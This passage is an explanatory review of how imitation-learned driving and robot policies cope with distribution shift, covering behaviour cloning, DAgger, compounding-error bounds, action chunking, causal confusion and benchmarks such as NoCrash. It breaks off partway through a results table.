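# Robustness of imitation-learned policies to distribution shift, and the role of architecture

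## What imitation learning is and how its robustness is measured

Imitation learning trains a machine to carry out a task by copying an expert. The expert, usually a person, drives the car or guides the robot arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. A learning algorithm then fits a function that reproduces those actions. Engineers favour this method when showing the right behaviour is easier than defining it with rules or a score to maximise. The trained machine often fails when conditions differ from the recordings, which is the method's best-known weakness. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes.

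### Behaviour cloning

A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps observations to actions. A demonstration is a recording of the expert at work, stored as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the expert took. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on these pairs by supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the expert's action as the label. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a formal account in which the learner has only the expert's trajectories and aims to do nearly as well as the expert on a reward it never observes.

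Training searches for the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. For N pairs of observation o and action a, it minimises the average negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 pays a penalty of about 0.1 on that example, and one that gives it 0.1 pays about 2.3. The average over recorded pairs stands in for the expected penalty over all the situations the expert would meet. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, many systems minimise the squared error between prediction and label instead:

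$$L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(o_i) - a_i\rVert^2$$

The two objectives coincide if the expert's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width centered on the prediction. Otherwise, minimizing squared error can produce a bad action, because the prediction that minimizes it is the average of the expert's actions. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average drives straight into it.

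In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA used imitation learning to train a driving policy. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. Their network, with about 250,000 adjustable weights (parameters), took one image from a forward camera and returned one number, the inverse of the turning radius. Training minimised the squared error against the human's steering. The team expected that a car trained only on human driving would slowly drift off the road because it had never learned to return, so they added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre. They labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and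 turns from one road to another.

### Two origins of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a policy was trained on and the inputs it meets in use. The drifting car is a case of policy-induced shift, in which the policy's own errors lead it to states absent from the demonstrations. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces this to feedback, since each action affects the next observation. Behaviour cloning minimises error over the states the expert visits, but performance in use depends on error over the states the policy visits. These two sets of states diverge as mistakes accumulate, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length. The paper gives the example of a car at a yellow light. The human's previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, so the policy comes to rely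 on it, and after one mistaken touch of the brake it goes on braking even though the environment hasn't changed.

Environment shift comes from a change in the world or the sensors. Here the useful question is whether the expert would act differently. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call a change visual if it alters the images at the start of a task, and behavioural if it alters the expert's actions. A change can be both. Sorted by that test, the main kinds of environment shift look like this:

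| Kind of shift | Example | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | new table colour, different lighting | unchanged |
| Corruption | blur, sensor noise, a partly covered lens | unchanged, if the image still holds the necessary information |
| Geometry, camera only | the camera stands elsewhere | unchanged in the robot's own coordinates |
| Geometry, objects or robot | an object lies elsewhere or has another size | different |
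| Dynamics | a heavier object, a more slippery surface | usually different, even where the image looks the same |

Changes in geometry and changes in dynamics require new actions for different reasons. If a carrot lies ten centimetres further to the left, the policy should still reach for it, and the image contains all the information it needs to do so. The policy has to apply the same rule to a new position. If friction changes and no sensor detects it, the same image requires a different action, and more demonstrations from the original setting would not help. Statisticians call only the first kind of change covariate shift, which *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) defines as a change in the inputs while the function to be learned stays fixed. The paper also reports, for tasks including vision and imitation, that networks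 are more robust to shifts in simple features than to shifts in complex ones.

How much a shift changes the image is a poor guide to how much it harms a policy's performance. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a set of real manipulation tasks, includes a door that unlocks after 60 degrees of rotation. The test doors look identical but need about 72 or 80 degrees, so a policy that has memorised the motion stops too early. A second test replaced the 60-millimetre doorknob with one 5 millimetres smaller. All four policies failed in all ten attempts because the robot missed the knob.

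The wider evidence mostly agrees. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues ran 885 trials on a real robot arm with three vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pre-trained models that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions. These policies generally coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that required new behaviour. The exception was a moved camera, which changes where everything appears in the image but not the motion the robot should make.

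### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing scores a policy's predictions on recorded data. The policy receives each frame from a recording of the expert's drive, and the tester compares its output with the expert's action, but the output does not affect the next frame. In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions determine what it receives next, so only this method exposes a policy to the consequences of its own mistakes. Many driving studies have relied on open-loop testing because closed-loop testing is slower and, on a real road, dangerous.

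In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well a model's error on recorded driving predicts its performance when it drives. They trained 45 driving models and let each drive in CARLA, a simulator of town traffic. Among the better half of the models, in a town and weather absent from training, squared steering error on the recordings correlated with the share of completed trips at only 0.39 in absolute value (1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings also included views from side-facing cameras and deliberate disturbances to the steering. Such recordings are closer to the views a car has after it leaves the expert's path.

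Timing explains another part of the gap. Small errors that alternate between left and right cancel out, but errors of the same size that always point left take the car off the road. A large error can also be too brief to affect the average much, because one bad second in a two-hour recording at ten frames a second is 10 frames out of 72,000. Two of the 45 models had similar prediction error, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

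Much stronger models still show the gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested current driving models on turns at junctions. NAVSIM, developers' main benchmark for comparing such models, scores short plans that start from positions at or near those the human driver reached. On NAVSIM, four of the models produced a successful plan for 86–95% of the turns. When driving turns in photorealistic simulators, the same four passed between 9% and 68%, depending on model and simulator, although the pass rule was more lenient. The study then rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, on turns that three of the policies normally passed. Rotation in the direction to which each policy was sensitive made between a fifth and a third of these turns fail. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. The open-loop NAVSIM scores were accurate for the states they covered, but few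 of those states had the car pointing slightly the wrong way.

Closed-loop testing measures robustness to environment shift only if the test environment differs from the one in the demonstrations. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) points out that popular benchmarks, including Atari games, test policies under the same conditions they were trained in. It introduces a maze environment with separate layouts for training and testing. Results under the training conditions are called in-distribution, and results under changed conditions are called out-of-distribution.

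### What an architecture assumes

A network's architecture is its layers, how they connect, and how the network represents inputs and outputs. Many different functions fit the same demonstrations equally well, but they can disagree on any other input. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes an inductive bias as something that lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution over another independently of the data. Architecture is one source of such preferences, and the training procedure is another.

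A fully connected layer links every input to every output with a separate weight, so its bias is very weak. If a lane marking appears in a part of the image where no training image had one, nothing in the layer's structure relates it to markings seen elsewhere. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. It also reduces the number of weights. For a colour image of 200 by 88 pixels, the first layer of the standard CNN that Codevilla and colleagues used needs about 2,400 weights, while a fully connected layer with 512 outputs would need 27 million.

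A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention. For each patch, the network computes from the content how much weight to give every other patch, then combines the patches using those weights. Distant parts of a scene can therefore interact from the first layer on. The built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of an image belong together is much weaker than in a CNN, so a ViT has to learn more of this structure from data. Recurrent networks process a sequence by applying the same function at every time step and passing on an internal state that serves as memory. This suits tasks in which one frame is not enough, such as judging the speed of another car, but memory also gives the policy access to its own past behaviour, which carries the risk seen in the yellow-light example.

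An assumption built into an architecture helps when it matches the task. A filter that finds lane markings anywhere in the image is useful, but a driving policy must also use their position, since a lane further to the left requires different steering. NVIDIA's network therefore has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, which can treat each position differently.

### Three remedies

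Data augmentation trains the policy on altered copies of the demonstrations, such as shifted, rotated or recoloured images. Each copy needs a correct action, which may differ from the demonstrated one. The driver's steering command is still correct when the road is recoloured, but not when the view is rotated.

Domain adaptation uses data from the target setting to adjust a policy trained in another setting. For example, a designer can use camera images from a real robot to adjust a policy trained in simulation. The designer must therefore know the target setting in advance and be able to collect data there, though some methods don't need expert actions from it.

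Transfer learning starts a policy from a network trained on other data or tasks, and either keeps that network's weights fixed (frozen features) or trains them further (fine-tuning). *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) found that a single demonstration could steer a pre-trained robot policy towards a new task, though the policy still completed the task unreliably.

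### Reading a robustness result

Suppose a new camera position lowers one policy's success rate from 100% to 60% and another's from 60% to 55%. The second policy looks far more robust when measured by the drop, which is 5 points rather than 40, but the first still succeeds more often with the new camera position. Someone choosing a policy to deploy needs the success rate under the shift. Someone studying how the shift affects a policy also needs the drop, though a drop can be small because the success rate was already low.

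The number of trials also affects how precisely success rates are measured. In tests by Codevilla and colleagues, the standard CNN succeeded on 4% of trips in the new town and weather, and a deeper one succeeded on 24%. Each figure comes from 25 trips, so the standard CNN completed one trip and the deeper one completed six. With so few trips, a measured rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 43%.

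Their experiment is still well designed, because each comparison varies one factor and fixes the rest. It also shows why a fair test of architectures has to equalise tuning effort. Adding data augmentation to the standard CNN raised its success in the new town from 4% to 36%, a larger gain than the extra depth gave. A team that tunes its own architecture carefully and runs the rival with default settings could therefore produce a gap of that size even if its architecture were no better. Differences between methods can also depend on training time. *ODE Policy* (2026) reports that its new method for generating robot actions had 30.1% success under unfamiliar conditions after one pass through the data, against 22.6% for an established method. With longer training, the new method only matched the strongest alternatives.

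Comparing architectures also requires equal data, parameter count and pre-training. In robot-arm trials by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, training the same VLA architecture on a much larger collection of robot data raised its success from 22% to 48% on shifts that changed both the image and the required behaviour. They also compared two VLAs whose only major difference was the language model, which had 7 billion parameters in one and 0.5 billion in the other. The larger did better on changed instructions, 35% against 18%, but with so few conditions the difference could be chance (p = 0.10). Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to one cause, because the two language models differ in their layers, size and training text.

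## How small errors accumulate: behaviour cloning and DAgger

Engineers encountered policy-induced shift before theorists analysed it. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (1989) reports that the network had 1,217 inputs, nearly all of them from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image, 29 hidden units, and 45 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It was trained on 1,200 artificial road scenes drawn by a program, with no human driving. The scenes showed the road at many positions and angles, and each was labelled with the curve that would take the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. In scenes where the van was near the verge, the label was therefore the steering that would bring it back. The trained network drove the van at half a metre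 per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

Pomerleau hoped to train later networks on a person's driving, and he warned that they would need examples of recovery from mistakes as well as of accurate driving. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he explained how he supplied them. The artificial scenes had taken about six hours to compute, and they differed enough from real roads to cause failures, as when a network trained on gentle artificial curves went wrong at a sharp real one. The scenes had protected the van against its own steering errors but had introduced an environment shift. He therefore trained on real camera images while a person drove, and used software to shift each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres. The software moved nearby pixels further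 than distant ones to preserve perspective, and adjusted the steering label for each new position. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20, the van's top speed. NVIDIA used the same approach in 2016 when it trained on shifted and rotated images.

The method works because lane keeping has simple geometry. If the van is a metre too far left, a short calculation gives the steering that corrects it. No comparable formula exists for a robot hand that has knocked over the cup it was reaching for.

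### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how much a small imitation error can raise the total cost of a task. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. Supervised learning controls ε because the demonstrations come from those states.

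Until its first disagreement, the policy has taken the expert's actions and has met the states the expert would have met, so ε describes it correctly. The chance of at least one disagreement within T steps is at most Tε, since the probability that any of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. After a disagreement the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and ε gives no information about its behaviour there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the chance of a disagreement by the worst cost gives

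$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

where J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert.

Take ε = 0.001 and T = 100, and let a run cost nothing until the first mistake. If the policy never recovers, it pays 1 on the step of the mistake and on every step after it. The chance that the mistake has happened by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and adding this up over 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 4.9. If the policy recovers after one step, each mistake costs 1 and the expected total is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Longer tasks widen the gap:

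| Steps (T) | Expected cost, no recovery | Expected cost, recovery after one step | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the policy does not recover from mistakes, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the total penalty. By 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, because most runs have already failed and the penalty cannot exceed 1 per step.

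The bound cannot be improved in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction uses the previous output as input. During training that input is always correct, but in use it is the learner's own output, so one wrong output leads to more. With the numbers above, the formula they quote gives about 4.7 mistakes per sequence, compared with the 0.1 expected from the training error alone.

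The same paper shows what has to hold for the cost to grow only in proportion to T. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road u is small, because a good driver corrects a wobble within a second or two. At a cliff edge u can be as large as the rest of the task. Now measure the error ε on the states that the learned policy itself visits. To compare the policy with the expert, imagine a series of runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Runs for neighbouring values of t differ in only one action, and this action adds at most u when the two disagree. Summing over all T steps gives

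$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Behaviour cloning does not measure this ε. A policy can have a tiny error on the demonstrated path and a large one a metre to the side of it, so it can fail even when mistakes are easy to correct if it has never learned how to correct them.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train a policy on the states it will actually reach. It works as follows:

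1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the newly labelled states to all earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that performs best on validation runs.

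In step 2, the expert may take over for a random share of the actions. Early policies make many mistakes, and without this help they fill the data set with states that a better policy would never reach. The expert's share must shrink towards zero over the rounds because the final policy acts alone.

The guarantee rests on a result from online learning, the theory of making a series of choices when the loss for each round becomes known only after the choice. A method has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the single best choice in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss for a round is the current policy's disagreement with the expert on the states that this policy reached. Retraining on all data so far has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. The policies' average loss on their own states therefore approaches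 ε_N, the loss of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. At least one of the N policies must do no worse than the average. For that policy, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where the last term does not grow with T.

The guarantee requires an expert who can label any state the policy reaches. The loss must also be strongly convex, which holds for the simple linear models that Ross and colleagues used but not for the weights of a deep network. The task must allow recovery from mistakes, because otherwise u can grow with T and make the bound quadratic in T again. Finally, ε_N must be small, so the policy class must contain one policy that imitates the expert well both on the ideal path and away from it. This is harder than fitting the demonstrations alone. Architecture matters here because a network that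 is too small or has the wrong structure will have a high ε_N however many labels the expert provides.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, where it can fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, and it chose a steering value five times a second. With behaviour cloning, the policy did not improve with more laps from the human driver, because the laps were nearly alike and contained almost no recoveries. The policy trained with SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that mixes several policies at random, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger collected one lap, or about 1,000 examples, per round. Its policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

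In Super Mario Bros., a platform game, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle, and no demonstration showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds added such positions to the training data, labelled with the expert's action. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, its policy travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert's share of control started at 100% and halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's help freed Mario from obstacles early on and so produced more varied data.

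A third test, on handwriting, has much weaker feedback. The model read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The small gain makes sense because the previous guess is a minor part of the input and doesn't affect the image of the next letter. In all three tests, the cloned model and the DAgger model had the same linear form, so their difference in performance came from the training data rather than the architecture.

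The main practical obstacle to DAgger is getting expert labels. A person has to judge the right steering for a situation that the learned policy's bad driving created, and a real vehicle has to enter that situation first. With a recorded data set, no expert is available to label new situations. In some driving studies, researchers instead disturb the car while the expert drives and record the corrections. Others adapt a policy trained on recorded driving to interactive driving.

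Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, tested another approach on simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained a set of cloned policies and a set of models that predict the next state, all on 200 human demonstrations per task. At each step, a planner uses these models to simulate 4,000 short action sequences and carries out the first action of the sequence that stays closest to demonstrated states. When the arm started further from its usual position than in the demonstrations, the planner raised success at putting a can into a bin by 20 to 30% over averaged cloned policies. With the usual starting positions, the two did about equally well. The method assumes that returning to a demonstrated state is possible and desirable, and its predictive models have to work in states where they had no training data.

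### When behaviour cloning avoids the penalty

Later theory complicates the case for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra argued in 2024 that the quadratic bound makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is. In a simple version of their argument, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and one of M candidate policies matches the expert exactly. For each candidate, let p be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during a complete expert run. The probability that a candidate agrees with the expert throughout n demonstrations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The demonstrations will therefore almost certainly rule out any candidate whose p is much larger than log(M)/n, a threshold that doesn't depend on T.

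The learned policy and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement. If R is the largest total cost a run can have, the extra cost is at most pR, or roughly R log(M)/n. For a task that the policy either passes or fails, R is 1, so the bound does not depend on the task's length. If every step can cost 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T.

Both bounds are correct. When disagreements are rare, p is close to Tε, so Ross and Bagnell's εT² is about the same as pT. Ross and Bagnell hold ε fixed as T grows, whereas Foster and his co-authors hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, so ε falls as T rises. Foster and his co-authors also proved that an interactive method such as DAgger cannot improve on their result in general without further assumptions about the policies under consideration.

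The result requires training with log loss, the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. It also requires a single policy for all time steps, since a separate policy for each step would make the number of candidates grow with T. Most importantly for practice, at least one candidate policy must match the expert. A linear function of 475 coloured pixels almost certainly cannot reproduce a person's steering, which would help explain why additional laps of training data did not improve the cloned kart driver, while DAgger succeeded on the track.

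### Why continuous actions are harder

A steering angle or a joint speed can take any value in a range, so a learned policy will never match the expert's action exactly. Because it disagrees slightly on every step, p equals 1 and the argument above gives no useful bound. The policy's performance then depends on whether these small differences shrink or grow over successive steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In this setting, any method that learns only from expert data can do exponentially worse in use than on the demonstrations if its policy is smooth, deterministic and based only on the current state.

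A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let x be a car's distance from the lane centre and u its steering correction, with

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$$

so that any deviation halves at each step if nobody steers. The expert starts at x = 0 and applies u = 0 throughout. A learned policy that outputs u = 0.6x + 0.00001 has an error of only 0.00001 on every demonstrated state. In use, however, its steering turns the system into x → 1.1x + 0.00001, and after 100 steps the car is about 1.4 units from the centre. With the same constant error but no dependence on x, the car would stay within 0.00002. The demonstrations can't distinguish these two policies because x never leaves zero in them.

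More varied demonstrations would resolve this, and the theorem does not apply when the expert data are sufficiently spread out. Pomerleau's shifted images gave the network that kind of information by showing how steering should change with position.

Another way to get it is to train on the expert's derivatives, the rates at which the expert's action changes as the state changes. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) builds on a method of this type called Taylor series imitation learning. That method's loss adds the largest mismatch in actions along a demonstration to the largest mismatch in their derivatives. In the example, the second term would penalise the slope of 0.6 even though all the data are at x = 0. The method relies on the expert's control being stable, so that small errors in the actions lead to only small errors in the state.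 It also needs the expert's derivatives, which an engineer can compute for a mathematical controller but a human driver can't supply.

### Action chunks and diffusion policies

The theorem also does not cover non-smooth policies, policies that depend on more than the current state, or policies whose randomness varies strongly between states. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie use this to explain the success of two designs common in robot learning, and report experiments in which such designs help.

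In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the policy uses a new observation, so most actions in a chunk depend on an older state. Suppose the faulty policy in the example observes x only every tenth step and repeats the same correction for ten steps. Over those steps, the system's damping removes nearly all of the old deviation, but the repeated correction adds back about 1.2 times as much. Choosing a new correction at every step multiplies the deviation by 2.6 over the same ten steps. After 100 steps, the chunked policy is about 0.0005 units from the centre instead of 1.4, even though it has learned the same wrong slope.

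The benefit of action chunking depends on the system settling by itself. If an object slips or another car brakes in the middle of a chunk, the policy responds late. A robot balancing a pole could drop it before the next observation. The best chunk length therefore depends on the task, and a chunk that prevents accumulated error in a scene where little changes can be too long when the surroundings change quickly.

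A diffusion policy starts with random numbers, which a trained network refines over several steps into an action or a chunk of actions. Because it samples from a distribution, it can choose one of several good actions instead of averaging them. Its output can also change abruptly between neighbouring states. Both properties place it outside the theorem, so the theorem does not prove that it must fail in the worst case. Each diffusion policy still has to be tested in closed loop to find out whether it recovers from errors.

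### Disturbed driving in a 2026 benchmark

Even a perfect copy of the expert can drift if wind pushes the vehicle or the steering responds imprecisely. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues make this point in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) and treat these disturbances separately from the policy's own errors. A driving benchmark published in July 2026 measures how well planners perform under such disturbances.

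*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu et al., 2026) tested five driving planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. The planners receive the positions of roads, vehicles and people rather than camera images. PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and PLUTO learned mainly by imitation, though PLUTO adds a layer of hand-written rules. PDM-Closed only follows rules. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning, practising in simulation and adjusting its behaviour to earn a higher reward for progress, safety and comfort.

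The benchmark adds random errors to each planner's acceleration and steering commands. Independent noise draws a new error at every step. Correlated noise changes gradually, with a typical correlation time of half a second, so it pushes the car in one direction for several steps. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A serious violation, such as causing a collision, reduces the score for that scenario to zero. The noise columns show scores at the strongest noise setting, averaged over three random seeds, with other vehicles replaying their recorded movements.

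| Planner | Main method | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

Without noise, four of the five planners score within about four points of each other. With correlated noise, the imitation planners lose between 29 and 42 points, while CaRL loses 7. All five do worse under correlated noise than under independent noise, even though the benchmark's formula makes the correlated error only about half as large at a typical moment. Correlated errors cancel out less. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

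The imitation planners had trained on artificially disturbed positions, but these standard recovery examples did not fully prevent drift. Diffusion Planner also drifted despite its diffusion output, though it differs from the other planners in too many ways to isolate the effect of that output. Accumulated imitation error can't explain the whole loss, because PDM-Closed doesn't use imitation learning and still lost 22 points.

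Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL learned to recover because random exploration during training often took it off course. That fits the theory, since CaRL practised on states that its own actions produced. But CaRL was the only reinforcement-learning planner in the test, and its reward resembled the benchmark's score. The researchers did not separate the effects of the reward, the closed-loop practice and the flexibility of the policy. An imitation planner trained with DAgger in the same simulator would have been a useful comparison.

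They also ran the planners on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco, many of them crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. Even without added noise, CaRL scored 72.6 there, PDM-Closed 48.1 and the three imitation planners between 34.0 and 37.5. The researchers loosened several scoring limits for these scenarios because the standard limits penalised safe human driving, so the drop from the original scores probably understates how much harder they were. Strong correlated noise lowered the planners' scores by another 4 to 11 points. Most of the imitation planners' drop in score in these cities came from the unfamiliar streets and traffic.

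## When more information makes a driving policy worse: causal confusion

A policy can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on recorded data while relying on something that never influenced the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration. Two networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the full camera image, including the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach low training error, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the first network doesn't brake, so the light stays off and the network keeps driving.

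Causal confusion occurs when a policy acts on something that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. Its usual symptom is that adding an input makes the driving worse, even though predictions on recordings stay as good as before or improve. This can happen even if the street stays the same. For example, suppose the policy can see the car's brake indicator light. The expert's foot controls the light during the demonstrations, but the policy's own output controls it in use, so the light no longer indicates that an attentive driver has seen a reason to brake.

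### Why recordings can't separate causes from correlates

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. The observation at time t has n components, and only some of them influence the expert's action. The rest are nuisance variables, which still correlate with the action because the previous observation and the previous action influence the current observation. For example, a pedestrian makes the driver brake, which turns on the brake light. A moment later the pedestrian is still there and the driver is still braking, so the light correlates with braking without causing it.

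An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Suppose a driver brakes in 10% of all frames, and 95% of the frames that follow a braking frame also show braking. Now let someone switch the dashboard light on at random moments. The driver ignores it, so

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

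where "do" marks the intervention. Behaviour cloning learns the first number. A policy that has to cope with its own mistakes needs the second. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have the right arrows.

Statistical tests on the recordings alone may not reveal which variables cause the expert's action. One standard test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous observation and action are known. In MountainCar, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, two true causes and one nuisance variable each carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action. Given the previous observation and action, none carried more than 0.03 bits, so the test would have ruled out the true causes too. This happens because the car's past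 largely determines its present state, so observing the present state provides almost no new information.

### Searching for the right graph

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced causal confusion in MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games by adding the previous action to each observation, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. With the same architecture and demonstrations, policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the added symbol lowered the prediction error on unseen demonstrations but also lowered the game score.

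Their remedy trains one network to behave like many policies, each using a different subset of the inputs. A string G of n ones and zeros states which components count as causes. For each training example the method draws a random G, sets the excluded components to zero and gives the network both the masked observation and G itself:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi(X \odot G,\ G),\ A\big)\big]$$

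Here ℓ is the prediction error and ⊙ multiplies component by component. A separately trained network first compresses each image into 30 or 50 factors. Thirty factors give about a billion possible graphs, too many to try one by one. The search therefore assigns each factor a single weight, estimated by linear regression from the graphs tried so far, and favours graphs whose factors have high weights.

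The evidence for these weights comes from either policy execution or expert queries. In policy execution, the policy for a sampled graph performs the whole task and receives a total score. In expert queries, the learner finds states where the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. Policy execution recovered most of the lost reward in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains a policy through repeated practice until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do the same in Hopper. Expert queries also helped in both tasks and used far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games.

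Both versions require more than recordings. Policy execution needs a score for each run and lets bad policies act, which would be unacceptable on a public road. The method also needs factors that separate causes from nuisances. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables by a random rotation, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They validated the remedy only in these synthetic settings.

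The symptom also appears in more realistic driving. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and co-authors in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where two policies had identical architectures but only one received the car's past positions. The policy with past positions predicted recorded driving better. But when it drove the car, it covered 145 units of distance and needed 2.9 interventions, while the other policy covered 269 units and needed 1.3 interventions.

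### NoCrash and the car that stays stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduces NoCrash, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator for studying behaviour cloning in traffic. It has 25 trips at each of three traffic levels. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision, and any collision above a set force ends the trip. Running a red light does not count as a failure by itself. The training data come from one town in four kinds of weather, and the tests add a second town and two new kinds of weather.

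Their main policy, CILRS, uses a 34-layer CNN that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. Its inputs are one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The demonstrator was a program with exact knowledge of every vehicle's and pedestrian's position. After training on ten hours of its driving, CILRS achieved these success rates:

| Test condition | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
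|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| New weather | 96% | 77% | 47% |
| New town | 66% | 49% | 23% |
| New town and weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

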